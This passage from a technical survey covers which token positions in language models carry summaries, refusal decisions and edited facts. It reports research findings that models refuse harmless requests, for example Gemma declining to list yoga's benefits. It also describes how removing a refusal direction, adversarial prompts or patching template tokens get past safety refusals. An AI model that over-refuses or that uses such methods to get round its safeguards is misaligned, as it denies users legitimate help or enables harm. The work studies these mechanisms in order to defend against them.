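The gains with images are small, at 0.3 to 1.4 points, and scores on a single benchmark typically varied by about a point between runs. But all six averages rose, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The improvement was most consistent on two image benchmarks, MMStar and M3CoT, where all four models were most accurate with BOS Summary. Results were mixed on a test of whether models report objects that aren't in the picture. The method also needs some tuning. Zhu and colleagues chose the layer separately for each model and benchmark, using a tenth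 of the data, which they excluded from the evaluation.

The summary itself may not be what improves the scores, because the change also makes BOS a weaker sink, which leaves more attention for the prompt. BOS lost 52 percentage points of attention in Qwen3-VL-8B and only 2 in Llama-3.1-8B, but Llama's score improved more. This suggests that freed attention is not the whole explanation, although the two models were evaluated on different tests. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't separate the two effects. One way to separate them would be to give the model the BOS summary of a different prompt. If the scores still rose, the benefit would have to come from weakening the sink rather than from information about the prompt in BOS.

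## End-of-sequence and chat-template tokens

Tokens at the end of an input can attend to everything before them, so they can collect information that a BOS token cannot. These are often end-of-sequence (EOS) tokens, which mark where a text stops, or chat-template tokens, which separate a user's request from the model's reply. Developers train some models to summarise a text at its EOS token. Chat models are not explicitly trained to do this at their template tokens, but a lot of information about each request still ends up there.

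### Why an EOS token can stand for a whole text

An embedding model turns a text into a single vector, and a search engine can find related texts by comparing these vectors. Developers often build embedding models from causal language models, which produce one vector per token. The last token's vector is a natural choice to represent the text because only the last token can attend to the whole text. Adding an end-of-sequence (EOS) token makes every text end with the same token, so any difference between two final vectors must come from the preceding text.

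Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, describe a typical design. They add an EOS token to each text and use its hidden state after the last layer as the embedding. They train the model on pairs of a query q and a matching document d, with the loss

loss = −log(e^(s(q,d)/τ) / Z)

where s is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings and τ is a constant that controls how much small differences count. Z is the sum of the same exponential over the matching document and many wrong matches, such as the other documents in the training batch. Suppose τ is 0.05, the right document has a similarity of 0.8 and the only wrong one has 0.6. The fraction is then e^16/(e^16 + e^12), or 98%, and the loss is about 0.02. If both similarities were 0.7, the fraction would be 50% and the loss 0.69.

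This loss uses only the EOS states, so training adjusts the whole network to gather useful information at that position. The first stage of training used about 150 million pairs generated by a language model. The largest resulting model, with eight billion parameters, scored 70.58 on a multilingual embedding benchmark, compared with 68.37 for Google's Gemini Embedding.

In such a model, the EOS token meets all three criteria for a bottleneck by construction, because its final vector is the model's only output. This doesn't show that an ordinary language model builds a summary at the end of a text.

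### Last token or average

The main alternative is mean pooling, which averages the vectors of all the tokens. No single token's vector then has to represent the whole text, but in a causal model most of the averaged vectors reflect only the beginning of the text.

Averaging works far better in models that haven't been trained to produce embeddings. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on seven search datasets with three ordinary language models. The table shows average scores from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean that relevant documents ranked nearer the top of the results.

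| Model | Last token | Mean pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemma2-9B | 5.7 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.7 | 12.4 |

The last token may hold information about the text despite its low scores. An ordinary model uses that position to predict the next token, so two texts on different subjects could have similar vectors there just because similar words are likely to follow. A probe might still recover the subject from those vectors, even though their cosine similarity is high.

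Training often reverses this ranking, so that last-token pooling outperforms mean pooling. In *M3DR* (2025), which trains a version of Gemma 3 to search document pages, last-token pooling scored 49.3 and mean pooling scored 35.9. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026) also found EOS pooling more effective than averaging.

In *Scaling Multilingual Semantic Search in Uber Eats Delivery* (2026), the top search result was correct for 18.1% of queries when the EOS token's vector represented the text, 3.0% with the last word's vector and 2.1% with the average of the token vectors. The last word comes just before EOS and can attend to the same content, so access to the text can't explain the sixfold difference. More likely, the model had learned to use EOS as a summary, while the last word's vector still mostly reflected the word or punctuation mark itself.

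The advantage isn't universal. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B to classify documents and found almost no difference between last-token pooling, which scored 0.853 and 0.866 on the two datasets, and mean pooling, which scored 0.864 and 0.851. In the same study, a trainable summary token at the start of the text scored barely above chance on one dataset and failed on the other, as expected with a causal mask.

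Some developers remove the causal mask instead. According to *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), the embedding models LLM2Vec and NV-Embed let tokens attend in both directions, so every vector being pooled can reflect the whole text. Another option is to let the model continue the text and average the vectors of the tokens it generates. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that this average represents the original text better than any single token. Every generated token can attend to the full original, which avoids the main weakness of mean pooling in a causal model.

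### Over-compression in long documents

Ding and colleagues wanted to give early tokens access to later text without training. An existing method, token prepending, puts a placeholder at the start of the text. Between layers, it copies the last token's hidden state into the placeholder so that every other token can attend to it.

They identify two bottlenecks in this approach. The attention-level bottleneck is the placeholder, which has to summarise the whole document for all the other tokens. The readout-level bottleneck arises when the embedding comes from the last token alone, which leads to the over-squashing Barbero and colleagues described.

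Their method, Hierarchical Token Prepending, addresses the attention-level bottleneck with one summary per sentence. It puts a placeholder before each sentence and fills it with the hidden state of the sentence's last token, usually a punctuation mark. It then copies these summaries to a block of placeholders at the start of the document, so any token can attend to a summary of any sentence. For the readout-level bottleneck, it averages the hidden states of all tokens at a middle layer. On the seven search datasets, the method raised the mean-pooling scores in the table above to 24.8 for Mistral, 25.9 for Gemma and 14.6 for Qwen.

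They also tested four datasets of longer documents, cutting each document off at either 512 or 8,192 tokens. These are the average scores:

| Method | Mistral, 512 | Mistral, 8,192 | Gemma, 512 | Gemma, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling alone | 16.6 | 26.4 | 24.3 | 34.5 |
| One summary placeholder, mean pooling | 18.0 | 26.9 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| One summary placeholder, last token | 4.8 | 5.4 | 24.3 | 18.6 |
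| Hierarchical Token Prepending | 19.3 | 28.5 | 25.9 | 35.7 |

Gemma shows the clearest sign of over-compression. With the longer limit, plain mean pooling gained about ten points, while the version with a single placeholder lost six. Mistral showed no such drop with mean pooling, so the problem depends on the model. Hierarchical Token Prepending had the best average in every column, but at 8,192 tokens it was only 1.2 to 2.1 points ahead of plain mean pooling. Most of its advantage over last-token methods on long documents therefore comes from averaging.

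The last token can become a useful summary without training, but only when predicting the next token requires one. A prompt that calls for a summary can make this work well for short texts. The last-token methods in these experiments used a prompt that ends with "means in one word:", so the model had to condense the text to predict the next word. On a sentence-similarity test with Mistral, a single placeholder with this prompt scored 68.5, compared with 53.6 for Hierarchical Token Prepending. The prompted method also did slightly better on the seven search datasets with Gemma, at 27.4 against 25.9.

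Ding and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for averaging. They let A(j,i) describe how much of input token i reaches position j through all the layers, with each row of A adding up to one. For a text of n tokens, the effect of a small change in token i on the embedding is then at most

- K·A(n,i) with last-token pooling
- (K/n)·Σ_j A(j,i) with mean pooling

where K depends on the number of layers. They argue that mean pooling is more robust because it draws on every position rather than only the last. But these are upper limits, and each adds up to K over all the input tokens. Mean pooling therefore redistributes the possible influence without increasing the total. In the earlier example of three tokens with evenly spread attention, mean pooling after one layer gives the first token 61% of the total and the last only 11%, while last-token pooling gives each token a third. The measured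 scores are better evidence for averaging than the theorem.

*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) points out that any weighted average of a document's parts blurs them together, especially when the parts cover different subjects.

When Ding and colleagues placed the same number of placeholders at fixed intervals instead of at sentence boundaries, search results were consistently worse on the two datasets they tested. The hidden state at the end of a sentence is evidently a better summary than one from an arbitrary point. These models were not trained to use full stops as summaries, unlike embedding models, which are trained to use the EOS token that way.

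### Extracting the refusal direction

The post-instruction tokens of a chat template fall between those two cases. Chat training rewards good replies, and a model predicts the first token of its reply from the last post-instruction token. Training therefore pushes the model to have the information it needs for that prediction at that position, including whether to refuse the request.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for this decision in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the hidden states at every post-instruction position and layer. For each position i and layer l, they computed

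r_i(l) = (average state for harmful instructions) − (average state for harmless instructions)

A template with five such tokens in a 32-layer model would give 160 candidate vectors. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on separate instructions and chose the one that most affected refusal when added or removed, while having little effect on other behaviour. Removing this refusal direction from the hidden states greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

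In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) took their candidates from the last five post-instruction positions. They explain that these tokens pick up less of the request's specific content. Since these tokens are the same for every request, a difference in averages can't come from the words at those positions.

The experiment shows that researchers can find a direction for refusal at the template tokens. It doesn't show that refusal depends only on those tokens, because Arditi and colleagues added and removed the direction at every token position, including those in the request and the reply. There may also be more than one such direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 refusal directions and found that the typical form of refusal varied with the direction.

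It is also unclear from the training examples whether the direction represents harmfulness, refusal, or both. Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the two averages differ in both respects.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by using requests that models had misjudged. They compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last post-instruction token in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. Both tokens can carry information from the entire request, but only the post-instruction token can also carry information from the template text that follows the instruction.

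At each position, they separately averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which average the hidden states of the misjudged requests were closer to.

| Request | Closer to, at the last instruction token | Closer to, at the last post-instruction token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | harmful, refused | harmless, accepted |
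| Harmless but refused | harmless, accepted | harmful, refused |

Hidden states clustered by the request's harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by the model's response at the end of the template. So the hidden states at the end of the instruction often represented harmfulness correctly even when the model gave the wrong response. Zhao and colleagues also examined the other post-instruction tokens and the tokens just before the end of the instruction. Only the hidden states at the last instruction token clustered both accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones by harmfulness in all the models.

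These groupings don't establish what the post-instruction token represents. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model might accept a harmful request because the hidden state at that position wrongly represents the request as harmless. The hidden state would then fall in the accepted group even if it encoded the model's judgment of harmfulness.

They therefore designed the reply-inversion test, which appends a question to each instruction asking whether it could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. A harmful request now calls for a word of agreement, so harmfulness and refusal push the answer in opposite directions. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average states of harmful and harmless instructions at the last instruction token. The conference slides by Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

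| Request in the question | Answer without steering | Change to the hidden states | Answer with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | add harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | No | add refusal direction | No |
| A dangerous request | Certainly | subtract harmfulness direction | No |
| A dangerous request | Certainly | add refusal direction | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction makes the model treat a cake as dangerous. Adding the refusal direction leaves the answer about the cake unchanged, but that could simply mean it had no effect. The last row is more informative because adding the refusal direction to a dangerous request changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If that direction represented harmfulness, it should have reinforced "Certainly".

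This test uses a narrow sense of refusal, answering "No" rather than "Certainly". A commenter on a LessWrong post about the paper objected that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction seems to prompt words associated with refusal, whose meaning depends on context. They also expected that a steered model would sometimes ignore the question and decline to answer if it weren't told to choose between "No" and "Certainly". The test is therefore good evidence that the two directions differ, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction represents a considered decision to refuse.

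Other studies support the distinction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. *LLM-VA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) also found nearly perpendicular directions for the decision to answer and the judgement of safety. But the separation varies by layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extracted the directions from the same two positions in Llama-3.1-8B and found them most similar around layer 12 and most distinct in layers 20 to 28.

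The ability to recognise harmful requests also seems to come before refusal training. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) used a linear classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests in 12 models from four families. These included base models, which have had no chat training, and models whose refusal behaviour had been removed.

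Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters to their chat versions. Probes detected harmfulness no more reliably after chat training than before. However, the MLPs' extra push towards refusal on harmful requests, at the position just before the answer, increased in all 18 pairs. They measured this push by comparing the scores of words typical of refusals with those of words typical of compliance. The median share of the push coming from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. Chat training thus seems mainly to connect an existing representation of harmfulness to the reply.

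### Latent Guard

If harmfulness is readable before the model's response is determined, it can help catch requests that the model wrongly accepts. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, a classifier that checks whether the hidden state at the last instruction token is closer to the harmful or the harmless group. It uses the chat model's own hidden states, so it doesn't need a second language model.

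They compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content. On harmful requests that had used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, Latent Guard was 75% accurate and Llama Guard 17.8%. On the other kinds of harmful request they tested, Latent Guard's accuracy was comparable or better. It was also particularly good at recognising harmless requests that the chat model had wrongly refused.

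The 75% figure comes from one of the categories where Latent Guard had the largest advantage, and even there it missed one in four requests. Accuracy on a set of only harmful requests also doesn't measure how often a classifier raises false alarms, so the harmless requests that were wrongly refused are an important second test.

Latent Guard still worked after Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the chat models to accept harmful requests. The harmfulness signal changed little, even though the models had stopped refusing. This is further evidence that the signal at the end of the instruction is separate from the decision to refuse at the end of the template.

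However, the signal at the last instruction token isn't always reliable. Chua and colleagues found that some harmful prompts that get past refusal leave the signal intact, while others suppress it, making the request look harmless there too. A guard that reads only this position would miss many of the prompts that suppress the signal.

### How much the first decision depends on the template

The results from misjudged requests show what each position represents, but not how much the reply depends on it. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this dependence in six chat models from the Gemma-2, Llama and Mistral families, with two to nine billion parameters. They proposed that safety decisions rely too heavily on information gathered at the post-instruction tokens (the "template region"), and called this template-anchored safety alignment.

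They first compared how much each attention head attended to the template and to the instruction from the last position of the prompt, using harmful and harmless requests matched for length. On harmful requests, some heads' attention shifted strongly from the instruction to the template. For example, one head in Llama-3-8B-Instruct attended to the noun "tea" in a harmless request but to the template's "assistant" token in a harmful one.

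This shift is suggestive but not conclusive. Less attention to the instruction automatically leaves more for other tokens, and those tokens may pass on little information, as attention sinks do.

Patching gives stronger evidence. Leong and colleagues ran a model on a harmful request and replaced the value vectors that the last position could draw on with those from a harmless request. They did this either throughout the instruction or throughout the template, and left the other region unchanged. They didn't patch the last position itself, because that would have changed the outcome directly. They measured the effect with a probe on the final hidden state that estimated whether the model would comply. The probe's average accuracy in cross-validation was 98.7%.

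They began with the heads that mattered most when both regions were patched, and gradually added the rest. Replacing the template's values in a few heads moved the model substantially towards compliance. Replacing the instruction's values had little effect, and in most models a large gap between the two remained as they added more heads.

Patching the instruction left the template's values unchanged, including everything the template had already gathered from the harmful request. The result therefore means that most of the relevant information reaches the last position through the other template tokens rather than directly from the request, not that the instruction is unimportant. A model whose first decision depends on so few positions may comply with a harmful request if something disrupts the information at those positions.

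Leong and colleagues also trained probes at each template position in Llama-3-8B-Instruct to separate harmful from harmless requests. In the middle layers, the signal at the last few template positions rose sharply when the model resisted an adversarial prompt but only modestly when it complied. They describe the weaker rise as a loss of information about harmfulness. But Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that hidden states at the end of the template follow the model's response rather than the harmfulness of the request, so a probe trained there on refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones may mostly detect refusal.

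### Extending the check into the reply

To make models less dependent on the template, Leong and colleagues continued the safety check while the model wrote its reply. They found that probes from the model's middle layers at the template tokens could also distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones, with fairly high accuracy over the first 50 tokens of the reply.

Their defence applies such a probe to each new token. If h is the token's hidden state and d is the probe's direction, the defence adds αd to h whenever h·d exceeds a threshold, where the constant α sets the size of the change. Adding d strengthens the signal that normally leads to refusal, so the model can stop partway through a harmful reply.

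They tested this with three sets of adversarial prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, success rates fell from 62–94% to 0–12%. In Llama-3-8B, they fell from 30% to 3% for one set and from 57% to 16% for another, while the third set never succeeded, even without the defence. These figures don't measure how often the defence interrupts harmless replies, which would matter just as much in practice.

Chua and colleagues found related signals in replies by averaging the hidden states over the first 32 tokens and extracting separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Both signals could appear in a reply even when the harmfulness signal had been missing from the prompt. They argue that the signals often appear too late in these cases, because the model has already committed to complying. Fine-tuning models so that the two signals rise together, in the prompt and in the reply, cut the average success rate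 of adversarial prompts by a factor of about 4.7 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Whether the template region is a bottleneck

Information about how a model will respond can be decoded from the chat-template tokens. Arditi and colleagues found a usable refusal direction at these tokens in all 13 models they tested. The last post-instruction token also reflects how the model will respond, even when that response is wrong.

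Leong and colleagues' patching serves as a removal test for refusal because it replaces the template's information in a run that would otherwise end in refusal. The template region passes this test too. Patching the instruction has a weak effect, which suggests that relatively little of the information behind the first decision bypasses the template.

The evidence on restoration is less direct. A restoration test would copy the template's hidden states from a harmful request into a run on a harmless one and check whether the model refuses. Adding the refusal direction does make models refuse harmless requests, but Arditi and colleagues added it at every token position, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the template alone is enough. Leong and colleagues' patching is a restoration test for compliance, since values from a harmless request move a run on a harmful one towards compliance.

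The case for a bottleneck is therefore fairly strong for the decision to start a reply with a refusal, although the bottleneck is a group of tokens, not a single token. The case is much weaker for recognising harm, because that information is already available at the last instruction token. It also weakens once the reply begins, because each new token can attend directly to the request and to the reply so far.

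In reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, support for refusal can appear far from the request. Weng and colleagues measured this support in six Qwen models and found that it stayed weak at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the reasoning, then jumped just before the answer. Their measure is partly biased towards this result because it looks for words that typically begin a refusal or an answer, and such words are unlikely in the middle of reasoning. Separate probes could detect harmfulness throughout the reasoning, though less clearly than at the start of the answer.

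## Choosing the position at which to edit a fact

Facts change, and models learn some of them wrongly. Retraining a model to correct one fact is expensive, so locate-then-edit methods instead find where the model recalls the fact and change a small number of MLP weights there. The choice of token position matters because these methods use the hidden state at that position as the trigger for the new fact. An MLP applies the same weights at every position, so any input that produces a similar state at the edited layer, at any position, will trigger the edit too.

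### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng and colleagues followed their causal-tracing experiments with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one matrix in one MLP layer. An MLP has two matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the incoming hidden state into a longer vector. The second, W, turns that vector into the MLP's output. ROME treats W as a memory, in which the input to W is a key k and the output Wk is the value stored under it. (These are different from the keys and values in attention.)

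To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes a key for the Space Needle. It runs the model on short texts that end with the name and records the input to W at the last subject token. The words before the name affect this vector, so ROME averages it over 50 random prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens to get the key, k∗.

ROME then searches for a value, v∗, that produces the new answer. It replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token with a trial vector and adjusts that vector by gradient descent until "Paris" becomes a likely continuation of "The Space Needle is located in the city of". A penalty keeps the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to the originals, so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

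The last step changes W so that it maps k∗ to v∗ while disturbing its other associations as little as possible. Let the columns of K be the keys already in the memory and the columns of V their values. If W is the best least-squares fit to these pairs, then WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. The new matrix Ŵ should also fit them as well as it can, but with the constraint that Ŵk∗ = v∗. Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier, the vector Λ, gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ gives

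(Ŵ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ, and therefore Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ

In practice, Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. To find Λ, multiply the new matrix by k∗:

Ŵk∗ = Wk∗ + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗

The product (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗ is a single number. If Λ is (v∗ − Wk∗) divided by that number, the number cancels, which leaves Ŵk∗ = Wk∗ + v∗ − Wk∗ = v∗.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96.4% with paraphrases. For the same question about a similar subject, the true answer was more likely than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. But the edits work in only one direction. An edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", where the subject is Seattle and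 the key is different.

### How much of an edit reaches other keys

For any other key k, the edit changes the MLP's output by the full correction, v∗ − Wk∗, multiplied by

k∗ᵀC⁻¹k / k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗

In an invented two-dimensional example, let C be the identity matrix I and k∗ be (1, 0), and suppose the edit must change the output for k∗ from (2, 1) to (5, 5). The full correction is (3, 4). A later prompt that produces the key (0.8, 0.6) gets only 0.8 of this correction, or (2.4, 3.2). A prompt that produces the key (0, 1) gets none of it, which is how the method protects unrelated facts.

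An edit's reliability depends on the state at the position that supplies its key, because 80% of the correction may not be enough to change the answer. Suppose "Seattle" originally scores 5 points higher than "Paris", and the full correction moves the gap by 6 points, so "Paris" leads by 1. If the rest of the network responds in proportion, 80% of the correction moves the gap by 4.8 points, and "Seattle" still leads by 0.2.

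The causal mask prevents words after the subject's name from changing the key at the name's last token, but words before the name can still change it. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, compared keys in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when the same fact appeared as a statement, a question or an instruction. Keys for the same fact had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.92, compared with about 0.04 for keys of different subjects.

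These similarities would equal each key's share of the edit if C were the identity matrix and all keys had the same length. In real models, C can magnify small differences between keys. Suppose C has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and k∗ is (0.8, 0.6). The key (0.92, 0.39) has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with k∗ but receives only 70% of the correction. Liu, Si and colleagues found this kind of magnification in Qwen. Replacing C with the identity matrix reduced the average change in the edit's output between wordings from 26.1 to 17.4. They argue that the replacement does little harm to unrelated facts because the keys of different subjects are already almost perpendicular.

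### Editing at other positions

Meng and colleagues also tried taking the key from other tokens at each layer of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token. Edits at earlier and later tokens generalised poorly to paraphrases, affected other subjects, or both.

In *Everything is Editable*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024) measured the difference on KEBench, a set of factual questions with paraphrases. They tested ROME and MEMIT, a later method that spreads the change over several layers and can make many edits at once.

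| Method | Position of the key | Original questions | Paraphrased questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | last subject token | 77.9% | 68.4% |
| ROME | last question token | 44.1% | 23.6% |
| MEMIT | last subject token | 74.8% | 64.3% |
| MEMIT | last question token | 37.6% | 27.1% |

ROME's accuracy on paraphrases was 88% of its accuracy on the original questions when the key was at the last subject token, but only 54% when the key was at the end of the question. This makes sense because the state at the end of a question can reflect all of its wording, so a paraphrase changes the key.

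An unstable key doesn't explain why accuracy also fell on the original questions. The choice of layer may be one reason. Geva and colleagues found that information about the subject reaches the final position mainly in the middle and upper layers, so a key taken from that position in an early layer may barely identify the subject. Editing at the end of a prompt can work in a later layer. RETS, which Liu and colleagues introduced in *Relation Also Knows*, takes its key from the last relation token at layer 36 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, and its edits succeeded 100% of the time with the original wording. The KEBench results are therefore good evidence for using the last subject token in ROME and MEMIT, but not in every editing method.

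### Whether causal tracing helps to choose a layer

ROME is built on the assumption that the best place to edit a fact is where causal tracing finds it. Meng and colleagues supported this by comparing averages, which showed that edits generalised best at roughly the layers where tracing had the largest effects. Hase and colleagues tested the assumption one fact at a time.

They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and used ROME to edit each one at nine different layers, one layer at a time. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. At the same layers, they measured the tracing effect by restoring the outputs of five neighbouring MLPs at a time. If tracing showed where to edit, edits should have worked better in layers with larger tracing effects.

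Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, while the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Using both explained 94.8%, barely more than layer alone. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, larger tracing effects went with slightly less successful edits (a correlation of −0.13).

These figures partly reflect how easy the edits were. Average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Failures at the last layer probably account for much of the variance that the choice of layer explained. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with paraphrases, with GPT-2 XL and with a second dataset. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained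 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some do, so an edit in one layer can override information from others. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) offers some evidence that edits override facts rather than erase them. Its method uses a small set of ROME or MEMIT edits to learn which of the edited model's weights to mask. The mask restored the original answer for over 80% of those edits and 70% of edits not used to learn it, so the old facts must still have been in the model.

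Hase and colleagues compared ROME edits at different layers, not with keys from different tokens, so this finding does not show that the token position is irrelevant. They also say that ROME works better on average at the last subject token, and that causal tracing helped reveal that token's role. They add that a fact-by-fact comparison of tokens would be stronger evidence than these averages.

Names whose last token isn't decisive would be a good test of where to edit. When GPT-2 XL recalls where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, Meng and colleagues' tracing points to "Mitsubishi", while restoring "Electric" has little effect. But "Electric" may be the better place to edit, because an edit keyed to "Mitsubishi" would also affect Mitsubishi Motors. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* describes a similar mismatch in the diffusion model DiffuGPT-m, where tracing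 pointed to the first subject token but edits worked best at the last.

Tracing can also give different layers for the same fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location led to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. Anyone using a method that edits a single layer would have to choose one of them.

Recent methods for editing short facts still mostly edit at the last subject token, but they choose layers in different ways. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes this token as the most effective source of the key in practice. *Moir* (2026) still uses tracing to choose six neighbouring layers in each model, while *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) chooses layers from the gradients for the old and new facts.

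The best layer may also depend on the type of knowledge. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) studied general rules, which a model can express as a formula, a description or a specific instance. The last subject token had the strongest effect in all four models it traced. But in GPT-J, the effect peaked in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions and in layers 13 to 15 for instances, so the paper's method edits the two groups of layers separately.

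*SCAN* (2026) suggests that factual recall also depends on positions other than the last subject token. It traced the components that contributed to factual answers in Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B. About half were at the last token of the prompt, and more than 75% were at either that token or the last subject token.

### Other facts about the same subject

Because the key at the last subject token is stable, an edit there can also change other facts about the subject. "Lionel Messi is a native speaker of" and "Lionel Messi plays for the club called" produce the same state at the end of "Messi", so an edited W gives both prompts the same new value. When Liu and colleagues used ROME to change Messi's native language to Chinese in GPT-2 XL, the model's output for his club also changed, from FC Barcelona to Shanghai Shenhua.

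RETS is designed to avoid this. The last relation token can attend to both the subject and the relation, so its key can differ between questions about Messi's language and his club. But the key may be similar for questions about other people's languages, so RETS adds a constraint that protects other subjects. The table shows results for GPT-2 XL. Its last two columns cover questions that the edit should not affect, and show how often the correct answer stayed more likely than the edit's new answer.

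| Method | Original wording | Paraphrases | Same relation, other subjects | Other facts, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 76.0% | 41.1% |
| RETS | 100.0% | 71.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% |
| RETS without the constraint | 100.0% | 67.2% | 35.1% | 86.9% |

RETS protects other facts about the same subject much better than ROME, but it does worse on paraphrases and somewhat worse on other subjects. It also makes generated text more repetitive. Averaged over the four columns, RETS scored 79.7 and ROME 78.4, but in GPT-J ROME scored slightly higher, 81.7 to 80.7. Moving the key changes which prompts an edit affects by mistake, but it doesn't make edits clearly better overall.

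Editing several facts about one subject causes a related problem. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 4,503 subjects with an average of 4.9 facts each. ROME, MEMIT and a similar method, PMET, performed much worse when all the edits were about the same subject than when each was about a different one. Fine-tuning and two other methods showed little difference, but they were generally less effective to begin with.

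Duan and colleagues traced the problem to the keys. When they used MEMIT to edit two facts about the same subject in GPT-J, the keys had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often. ROME's algebra shows that if two edits have the same key, the second makes W map that key to its own value, which replaces the first edit's value. The first new fact survives only if the second value happens to preserve it.

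One solution is to find a single value that gives all the new facts at once, as MEMIT-Merge does. Liu, Si and colleagues found that these joint values are fragile. They measured how much random noise they could add to a value before accuracy dropped below a threshold such as 90%. The average tolerance was 92.9 for separate edits and 23.3 for joint ones. The average change between wordings was 26.1, so joint edits often worked when the prompt was a statement but failed when it was a question or instruction. Their method, RoSE, replaces C with the identity matrix and finds the value using several wordings of each fact.

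Edits can also disturb facts they were not meant to change. *SUIT* (2025) compared hidden states before and after editing and found the largest changes at the last token of names. It restricts keys and values to selected directions, so hidden states at that token change less for unedited facts.

### Text without a marked subject

A paragraph about someone's career may contain dozens of names and facts, so it has no obvious subject token to take a key from. Deng and colleagues' method, UnKE, edits at the last token of the question because that token can attend to the whole question. It trains all the weights in a single layer rather than changing one matrix. It also penalises changes to the states of the question's other tokens and of tokens in ordinary text.

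Long answers are difficult to edit because one edited state has to influence every token that follows. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025) found in *AnyEdit* that MEMIT and a related method, AlphaEdit, became much less effective when the new text was longer than 30 tokens. AnyEdit therefore splits the text into chunks and edits the state at the token just before each one. The first key comes from the end of the prompt, the second from the end of the first chunk, and so on.

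The table shows how closely Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reproduced the new text on two benchmarks, measured by ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap that runs from 0 to 100. The full-layer version of AnyEdit trains a whole layer, as UnKE does.

| Method | UnKEBench, original | UnKEBench, paraphrased | AKEW, original | AKEW, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 25.9 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 17.3 |
| MEMIT | 38.0 | 28.7 | 39.0 | 25.7 |
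| UnKE | 91.0 | 67.0 | 90.4 | 29.3 |
| AnyEdit | 94.9 | 80.0 | 95.1 | 43.5 |
| AnyEdit, full layer | 98.8 | 82.6 | 99.0 | 33.0 |

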